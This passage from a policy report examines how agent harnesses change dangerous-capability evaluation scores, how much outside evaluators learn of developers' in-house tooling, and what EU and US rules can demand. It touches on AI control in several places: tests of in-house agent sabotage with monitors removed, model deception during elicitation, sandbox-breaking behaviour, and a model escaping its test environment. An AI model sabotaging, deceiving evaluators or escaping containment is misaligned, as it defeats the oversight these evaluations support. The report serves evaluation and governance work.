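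| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference (points) | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
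| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores are 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, a difference of 37 points, but they come from different effort settings. The difference is 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and just over 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, and it used 49 percent fewer tokens across the games that the model solved in both harnesses. The improvement therefore came from preserving what the model had already worked out, and a tester who spent more on the Standard harness would have paid for the model to solve the same problems repeatedly.

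The Standard harness puts every company's model through the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent figure. The higher figure is more relevant for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to handicap the model.

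OpenAI investigated the July results because it found the low scores puzzling, and a high score on a well-known benchmark is good for business. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model easier to release, so a developer has less commercial reason to look for faults in the harness. A safety team may look anyway, but outsiders can't assume it looked as hard as OpenAI did with the July results.

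OpenAI sells access to the features that made the difference, so the harness in this case was not secret and ARC Prize could run the comparison itself. A gap this large would not necessarily appear on other tests. Agents do better in these games if they remember what they have learned over hundreds of moves, so a harness that doesn't retain that information lowers scores severely, which it would not do on a short chemistry question.

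### Comparisons that found little difference

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own harnesses with the two commercial agents by the length of task a model can complete. When the data were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code outperformed METR's harness in 50.7 percent of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

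One of METR's harnesses was a version of ReAct, so a very simple loop can match a product that a company has spent heavily on. METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex have no great advantage in its tests because people mostly use them interactively, checking in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, even though no user was present.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out a weakness in many of the other comparisons. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so running the same harness twice also changes which tasks a model solves. Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on a well-known set of software repair tasks and two other benchmarks, then repeated the runs unchanged. Changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as repeating the run did. Where the data could set an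 upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

Two other studies also found small differences between harnesses. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on repairs to business software, with five runs on each of 101 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code scored 68.5 percent and GitHub Copilot 65.1 percent. With Opus 4.5, Copilot was ahead by one point. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is more relevant to in-house agents because its tasks are long pieces of AI research and development. It ran three models in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the harness made by each model's own developer. The choice of harness changed a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035. The average over three attempts varied more, by up to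 0.055 for one model. A better harness mainly made good results more consistent, so a tester who counts only the best of several attempts will see less of that benefit.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) helps explain why some studies find large effects and others almost none. Lewis changed only two things in a harness. The new version shortened the results of older tool calls as the context filled up, and it stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context of only 20,480 tokens, the number of software repairs the model completed rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the gain was so large because the context was so small.

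The same explanation fits much of the other evidence. In the studies that found small differences, every harness gave the model the basics it needed for the task. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, one harness lacked a memory the task required, and on CORE-Bench the harness seems to have been a bad match for one model. An evaluator who uses a good current harness suited to the model can therefore expect other good public harnesses to give similar results on ordinary programming tasks. But none of these studies included an in-house agent from a leading developer, and none of those that found small differences tested a dangerous capability.

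### How large a gap an inability claim can survive

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve a share *T* of some set of tasks, and the published test gives a lower score, *s*. The inability claim holds for the company's own use of the model only if

harness gap < *T* − *s*.

If *s* is 30 percent and *T* is 50 percent, the claim fails once the strongest in-house harness adds 20 points. But on a test of 100 tasks, a score of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, so a gain of about 11 points might be enough.

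Percentage points are a poor unit for carrying a gain from one test to another. As Gundlach and colleagues note, moving from 94 to 95 percent often takes a larger improvement in ability than gaining a point in the middle of the scale. They use log-odds instead, which for a success rate *p* means the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The distance from 30 to 50 percent is then

ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.85.

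That means the odds of solving a task have to rise by a factor of 7/3. The next table converts some of the measured gains to log-odds and shows the success rate a model starting at 30 percent would reach with the same gain. It leaves out ARC-AGI-3, whose score measures efficiency rather than success rate.

| Comparison | Change in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Result from a start of 30% |
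|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, from CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 42.2% to 77.8% | 35.6 | 1.57 | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 on harder GAIA questions (Starace) | 56% to 84% | 28 | 1.42 | 64% |
| Sonnet 5 on Linux tasks (*OS-Bench*) | 11.0% to 23.1% | 12.1 | 0.89 | 51% |
| Software repair with a small context (Lewis) | 25.4% to 42.6% | 17.2 | 0.78 | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 on business software (*BC-Bench*) | 65.1% to 68.5% | 3.4 | 0.15 | 33% |

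The 12-point gain in *OS-Bench* would just carry the model over the threshold, because the odds of success more than doubled from a low base. Lewis's change added 17 points but would fall just short. These projections are only illustrative, since a harness may not add the same log-odds on every task and the first three rows show unusually large gaps. Still, they show that differences between harnesses that anyone can use are sometimes big enough to overturn a claim with a 20-point margin.

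An unseen harness could add more than the largest gain measured on public ones. If a model scores 30, 33 and 36 percent in three harnesses, it can reach at least 36 percent, but the results don't rule out any higher score, up to 100 percent, in a fourth. An in-house harness is also not a random draw from the same population as the public ones. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a developer can train a model inside its own harness and adjust the harness to the model, which outsiders cannot do without the model's weights.

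Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the same model scored 99.95 percent in the company's open-source harness, which gives it a command line and file tools. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two figures may come from different sets of games. But if the claim is even roughly right, the leaderboard score greatly understated what the model could do in a harness with tools.

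Developers can also search for better harnesses automatically. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on software repairs, then used a program called Meta-Harness to improve one of them with feedback from the tasks. Scores rose with all three models tested. The program tuned the harness on the same tasks that measured the improvement, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. A company with plenty of computing power could run a longer search on its own work and never publish the result.

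Public comparisons still help an assessor judge how likely a large gap is. If several strong harnesses give similar scores, and those scores have stopped rising as the budget grows, a hidden gain of 20 points is less plausible. In the Institute's capture-the-flag results, scores were still rising with the budget. To find a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues advise running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. Because of the randomness that Liu and Han measured, the best of several scores will tend to be partly luck, so a tester should repeat the best run before relying on it.

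One result above *T*, in any harness, refutes the inability claim, while a result below *T* shows only that the harness used was not enough to reach it. The result above *T* must be valid, though. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had located a benchmark's answers online, and they discarded one harness because its built-in examples included test questions.

### Which harness matters for which threat

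The in-house harness is the right one to test with when the harm would come from the in-house agent. If a developer claims that a model cannot automate AI research, the relevant system is the model running in the company's own harness, with the company's code and computing clusters. A low score in a public harness comes from a different system. *Beyond Final Scores* gives some reason to expect modest differences between harnesses on research tasks, but it compared public harnesses on benchmark tasks, without the internal tools that OpenAI's researchers say their agents use well.

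OpenAI's agents often get help from staff on longer tasks, which complicates the comparison. A test of the claim that a model cannot do research alone should exclude this help, but excluding it understates the risk that agents and staff together could speed up AI development dangerously.

Tests for sabotage by an agent inside the company also need the in-house harness, since it determines which systems the agent can reach and what it can remember between steps. A claim that an agent is unable to commit sabotage assumes that safeguards are off, so a test of that claim should keep the in-house tools and memory but remove any monitors that block actions. A separate test with the monitors running would show whether they work.

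The in-house harness matters less for misuse by outsiders. A criminal who pays for access to a model does not get the developer's internal tools, and much of what makes those tools useful, such as knowledge of the company's codebase, would not help with an attack. In-house agents are also tuned mainly for software and research, which may help with computer intrusion, since that is largely programming, but there is little reason to think it helps someone seeking advice on growing a pathogen. For an unskilled attacker, the relevant harness is a product already on the market. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that low-budget results are informative about misuse by people with few resources, and high-budget results about what well-resourced groups could achieve.

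Well-resourced groups might build something comparable to an in-house harness. Lewis, working alone, found changes that raised the number of completed repairs by two-thirds under a tight context limit, and CodeEvolve matched AlphaEvolve on some problems after Google described how AlphaEvolve worked. Such groups might also steal a harness. Gundlach and colleagues note that the harness behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March, and argue that companies should protect harnesses as well as weights. A stolen harness would be useful at once if it worked with any model, but much less useful on its own if it relied on a particular model or on services inside the company.

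A skilled attacker's harness could even be stronger than the developer's at breaking into systems, because the attacker would tune it for that task while the developer's engineers tune theirs for everyday work. A developer that tested only with its in-house coding agent could still underestimate what a hostile government might do with the model. Testing for that threat requires a harness that specialists in attacking computer systems have built and improved for the task.

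## What do evaluators outside the company see of its tooling?

Most people who want to know whether a model is dangerous have only the developer's system card. Academic researchers can test the model once it is on sale. A few organisations, such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, get access before release, and METR has also read some of Anthropic's internal documents. None of this guarantees that outsiders learn how the company's own harnesses work.

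### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) covers several kinds of test. The table lists four findings with the conditions or comparisons Anthropic gives for them.

| Subject | Finding | Condition or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber abilities | No sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities | Did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card |
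| AI research | Far from able to substitute for Anthropic's scientists and engineers | At or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1; no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI |
| Behaviour as an agent | Refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested | Ran in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production |
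| Covert influence campaigns | More capable than Opus 5, slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 | A version of the model with reduced safety training |

Claude Code is on sale, so outsiders can run a similar test of how the model behaves as an agent. The cyber comparison is harder to interpret. Running several models in one harness shows which does best there, but if the harness is poor, the ranking may be right while every score is too low.

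The finding on AI research rests partly on the pace of work inside Anthropic, which reflects the in-house agents even if nobody describes them. If a better harness made researchers much faster, the measured pace should eventually rise, but only Anthropic has the records needed to calculate it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. Anthropic says external testing agreed with its own assessment of the model's research abilities. This agreement is stronger evidence if the external evaluators used a strong harness, because two weak harnesses can miss the same ability.

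In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's results on 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. The difference is about 0.68 in log-odds. Changing only the harness added more than that in several of the comparisons described earlier, though on other tasks. Anyone estimating the most flaws the model could find therefore needs to know about the harness too.

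*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's account of one of the biology tests, in which teams did research with the help of Mythos 5.2. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic linked to particular products and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's abilities. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. Better tools might have raised the scores, but Anthropic also found failures of judgement that tools probably wouldn't fix, such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work is.

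### Researchers with ordinary access

Academic researchers are independent of the developers, but they often test weaker models than the best available and omit important settings from their papers. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* measures how often this happens. It identified 18,574 papers evaluating language models, published between January 2022 and the start of April 2026. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the date of the tests. Of the full texts on reasoning models, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that can decide whether a model passes.

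In the median paper, the model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model that has an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated test dates used for other papers inflate the larger figure, or researchers who report their dates also tend to use newer models.

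*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small weaknesses in a test can add up. Suppose a test has nine aspects, such as reasoning, tools and the harness, and each preserves 95 percent of the model's best performance. If the effects multiply, the test as a whole preserves 63 percent. If each aspect preserves 90 percent, the total falls to 39 percent. *Frontier Lag* cautions that real effects are not independent and can compensate for one another. The audit also did not rerun any tests, so it does not show which papers reached wrong conclusions.

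The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist. Researchers could fix much of the problem by using it, because they know which settings they chose, but it would not help them find out what harness the developer's staff use.

### Three levels of access before release

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe what a developer could give evaluators who test a model before release. They consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, then combine them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

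| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send requests, read answers and reasoning, use versions without safety training or filters | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model chooses words, the probabilities of those words | Full view of the model's internal calculations, custom training methods |
| Tools and harness | System prompt, permissions, list of tools and harnesses | Settings for tools and data connections, sampling settings | Architecture of the harness |
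| Developer's own tests | Assertions about results and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

An evaluator at Level 1 learns which tools the model has, but the developer doesn't explain how the harness constructs prompts and manages the control loop until Level 3. Leaving out that explanation is a serious omission for anyone trying to estimate a harness gap. A list of tools would not have revealed either of the two memory settings that limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3.

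Charnock and colleagues put the architecture at the highest level because it is commercially sensitive and could help attackers if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest sharing the material through servers that cut off access after an agreed period to reduce these risks. Other industries use non-disclosure agreements, supervised document rooms and logs of which files a visitor opened.

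Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly within developers' reach today, whereas Level 3 goes beyond the current state of the art. But the architecture is at Level 3 partly because the levels bundle different kinds of access together. A developer could explain its harness to an evaluator who has only Level 1 access to the model, and Charnock and colleagues stress that companies need not offer the same level of access to everything. For assessing a harness gap, that explanation would probably be more useful than access to the model's internal calculations.

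Even full Level 3 access might not cover an in-house agent. Charnock and colleagues list harness architecture under "deployment configurations", which are meant to show evaluators what the deployed system can do. A developer could fully describe its product's harness and leave out a different one that only its engineers use. An evaluator would have to ask about internal deployments as well to learn about that harness.

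Level 2 offers some help to evaluators who must supply their own harness. With suitable examples and enough time, an evaluator who can train the model further could adapt it to a harness other than the developer's.

At every level, the developer also tells the evaluator something about its own tests. At the lowest level, it may give only a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full transcripts would show much more, including whether the model failed because of the harness. They might also expose the methods used to build it, which is one reason companies are reluctant to share them.

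Charnock and colleagues based their levels on published accounts of access, so private arrangements may be more generous than the table suggests.

### How long evaluators have

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had much less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

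Evaluators can run existing tests in an existing harness within a week, but building a strong harness takes several rounds of work. In each round, they run the model, read the records of its failures, work out which failures the harness caused, and change the harness. If a round takes two business days, evaluators can complete two rounds in a week and ten in 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build a custom harness, adapt their methods or rerun tests that went wrong.

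A harness built for earlier models can also be wrong for a new one. The CORE-Bench team didn't know that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code until Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, told them. Evaluators with only a few days before a launch might not get to try a second harness. They also have little time to repeat runs, so they can't easily tell a real improvement from luck.

A short access period also makes other kinds of help less useful. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed information is of little use to evaluators who have no time to study it. If a developer handed over a full description of its harness two days before the deadline, it would disclose a great deal without making the test much stronger.

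Longer access takes up the company's staff time and can delay a release. It also increases the chance that the model will change after the evaluators receive it. Something similar happened with Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, which made the test more conservative. If the released version had been the stronger one, the early version's failure on a test would have been much weaker evidence that the released version lacked the capability.

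### What government testers receive

Government evaluators get some of the most sensitive information that companies share. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The companies have also shared details of how the safeguards work, their known weaknesses, the rules about forbidden content and the scores the filters assign.

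All of this helps the institutes find ways past the safeguards, but they can't learn from it how well the model could perform in a better harness, which an inability claim depends on. It does weaken the argument that a harness's design is too sensitive to share, since a description of a safeguard's weaknesses could be at least as useful to an attacker.

Developers have a stronger motive to share information about safeguards than about harnesses. Testers who find a hole in a filter help the company fix its product, but if they find that a better harness makes the model dangerous, the company may have to delay a release or add restrictions. Because these arrangements are voluntary, the company can choose which kind of testing to support.

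The Institute continues to test new models, and Help Net Security lists it among the organisations that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. It can also build its own harnesses, though a developer's engineers could plausibly build better ones for tasks they know well.

### What developers promise evaluators

Companies' written safety policies give outside evaluators few rights to insist on seeing more of the tooling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

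Several criteria bear directly on harnesses:

- **Outside input into how tests work.** No company scored above 25 percent for letting third parties vet or help to design its evaluation protocols.
- **Repeating the company's tests.** Anthropic scored 50 percent and OpenAI 25 percent, the two highest scores, but neither company made outside replication mandatory.
- **Thorough elicitation.** OpenAI scored 90 percent for describing several ways to bring out a model's abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75 percent. Five companies scored zero.
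- **Later improvements.** Seven companies scored 10 percent or less for explaining how they account for further training, better harnesses and similar changes after a model's initial training.
- **Freedom to publish.** All 12 scored zero for a commitment to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

OpenAI's scores show that a company's policy can describe careful testing and elicitation in detail without giving outsiders the right to check the harness. Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Some of the scoring is also subjective.

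### METR's review of a risk report

Evaluators can also check a company's reasoning by reading its evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so these could no longer show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead.

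METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, drew on a good deal of non-public evidence. Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the survey questions, and details of how it followed up on the answers. It later sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and information about how staff used the model.

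METR also had material from its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For that review, METR received the unredacted report, which contains five passages that the public text omits, along with a draft of another internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The May review's list of evidence does not include an in-house harness or a description of one, although some of the answers may have touched on the subject.

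The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its harness and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff therefore had to guess how much a better harness would add. METR doubted that people could judge this accurately, especially for a model they had not used for long. Its controlled trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it sceptical of such estimates in general.

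The answers could not support a claim of very low risk because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 45 percent and a 1 percent estimate. Five of the 16 initially chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

The Risk Report then stated that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15. The report also left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the harness. This made the result look slightly stronger than it was, because ruling out a replacement researcher after any improvement is a bigger claim than ruling one out after a modest improvement.

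METR also objected to how Anthropic ran the survey. The title and introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model required a higher safety level, and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged answers that implied less risk, as could following up only with people whose answers suggested more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, however. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an option for a chance below 1 percent and a better account of how much access each person had to the model.

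METR also found a gap in the argument. AI that cannot fully replace researchers might still do all the engineering and experiments while people choose the overall direction. That could speed up AI development enormously without meeting Anthropic's test of full automation. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was unsure whether this was enough to make the risk low.

METR agreed with the Risk Report's conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence comes mostly from outside Anthropic, so a large harness gap could in principle undermine it. Public use makes such a gap less likely, however, because many customers had time to build good harnesses and none is known to have produced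 an automated researcher.

The review ran from 6 March to 27 April. It did not cover Mythos Preview, the company's most capable in-house model, which staff were already using when the review began.

Anthropic could have asked METR to remove sensitive information or vetoed publication altogether. It did neither, and METR published a critical review without redactions. METR still wants future agreements to drop the general veto, because an outsider reading a favourable review cannot tell whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. Not every risk report gets this kind of review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, could request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one.

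### Evaluators who see internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a later, wider exercise that deals directly with in-house agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its work was progressing.

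This kind of access lets outsiders test a private model without delay, and they can learn from information about internal use what the harness and its surroundings make possible. They would still need a paired test to measure the harness gap.

By November, METR had also estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. thezvi puts the estimate at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, for an internal model that he considers reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for AI research. The central estimate is just under the twofold acceleration that Anthropic used as a marker in the card for Opus 5.5, but the upper end is well above it. Such an estimate includes the effect of the in-house harness but cannot separate it from the effects of the model or the people using it.

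## What can regulators require developers to show?

METR could read Anthropic's internal evidence because Anthropic agreed to share it. The European Union can demand information and access from developers, and fine those that refuse. California requires large developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally, and New York will do so from January 2027. The table compares the main rules. (The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.)

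| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | Voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Covers internal use? | Disputed if the model is not on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers the harness? | Not by name, but the Commission can demand tools and source code | Yes, in its rules on testing | Not by name | Not by name |
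| Who receives the information? | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Is it public? | Business secrets stay confidential | Full reports go to the regulator | Safety policy public, internal-use summaries confidential | Safety policy public, internal-use reports go to the regulator |
| If it is false or missing | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No penalty of its own, but the Act's fines apply | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

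### Information and access under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, and adds stricter duties for the most powerful ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

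The simplest of these powers is the request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documents developers must keep under the Act, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them.

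In such a request, the Commission could ask which harness the testers used, which ones the company's engineers use, and whether anyone at the company has compared them. If the Commission needed an existing comparison to assess compliance, the developer would have to hand it over. But if nobody had run one, the developer could truthfully reply that no results exist. Article 91 covers documents and information and does not mention new tests, so a company that expects awkward results has a reason not to make the comparison.

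The Commission can also test a model itself under Article 92. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this as a possible next step when a developer's answers are insufficient. The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for much more than the API access that outside evaluators usually get, including source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how much work it must handle, which matters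 for tests with many long runs. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

Whether these powers cover a private harness is less certain. The regulation is about access to a model, and the AI Act treats models and the systems built from them separately. A developer could argue that its in-house agent platform is a separate system and therefore outside the scope of a model evaluation.

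The Commission would have good replies. The regulation mentions tools and source code, and employees normally reach the model through the company's harness. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law) says that the rules for models should also apply when a model forms part of a system, according to a copy published by the Future of Life Institute. The regulation is too new for the courts to have settled the point.

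The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other AI provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution against bias is sensible but could count against the people best prepared for the work, because evaluators usually learn how a developer's tools behave by working with developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to weigh experience against independence.

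### What the Code requires of tests

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detail on how to test a model. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show compliance with the Act.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's AI company has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they do.

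The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on elicitation, set out in Appendix 3.2, as two requirements. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Those methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and "the model’s expected use context". The examples include changing the harness, the tools and the amount of computing power a model can use while it works.

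The two requirements could lead to different results for an in-house agent. Suppose a developer tests a model's ability to do AI research with the best harness on the market, while its engineers use a better one that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer could plausibly claim that its test was state of the art, but it would have more trouble claiming that the test matched the expected use context if that context includes its own research department.

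The summary does not limit the expected use context to customers, and another part of the Code supports the wider reading. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must describe how a model has been used and how they expect it to be used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Since the Code treats work on other models as an expected use, it would be odd to exclude that use when the developer chooses a harness for testing.

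This reading is an inference from two provisions, and the Code does not explicitly require developers to test with their in-house harness. A developer could reasonably argue that "matching" a context means using tools of similar strength, not the same software, but would then need some evidence that the tools were similar. The most direct evidence is a paired test. The duty would also depend on the risk, since in-house tools matter much less for tests of misuse by outsiders.

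Measure 7.1 might also let the regulator see one part of a harness. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposes criteria for checking whether companies comply. One criterion is whether the company has supplied the system prompts, or standing instructions, for all its AI systems that use the model. Read literally, "all" would include the company's in-house agents.

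GovAI suggests comparing the prompts a developer supplies with those that outsiders have extracted from its products and published. This would catch a false prompt for a public chatbot, but outsiders have had no chance to extract the prompts of an in-house agent. Even an accurate prompt would reveal little about the agent's memory, retries or budget.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. A developer that has signed the Code could tell the AI Office that staff use a model to write research code and monitor training runs, but not describe the harness. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that signatories of an open letter to EU leaders argue more broadly that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to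 verify claims about matters such as evaluation results.

### Models that are not on the European market

The AI Act clearly covers a model on sale in the EU, even if the developer's staff use it with a private harness. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether the Act also covers models that only the developer can use.

The case against coverage starts with the wording of Article 2. In a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act applies to companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it in the EU. If lawmakers had wanted to cover the internal use of models too, they could have used the same phrase for both. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or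 model is placed on the market or put into service.

Apollo Research acknowledges the argument from the wording of Article 2 but favours reading the exclusion for research and testing as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, testing ends once staff start using a model for ordinary work.

The recitals give this view some support. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer of one of the most powerful models therefore cannot rely on this exception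 for its in-house agent. The developer could still argue that it never put the agent into service in the EU, especially if all the staff who use it are in the United States.

The Commission's statements about when its rules apply are not fully consistent. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of its training, until the model is retired. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

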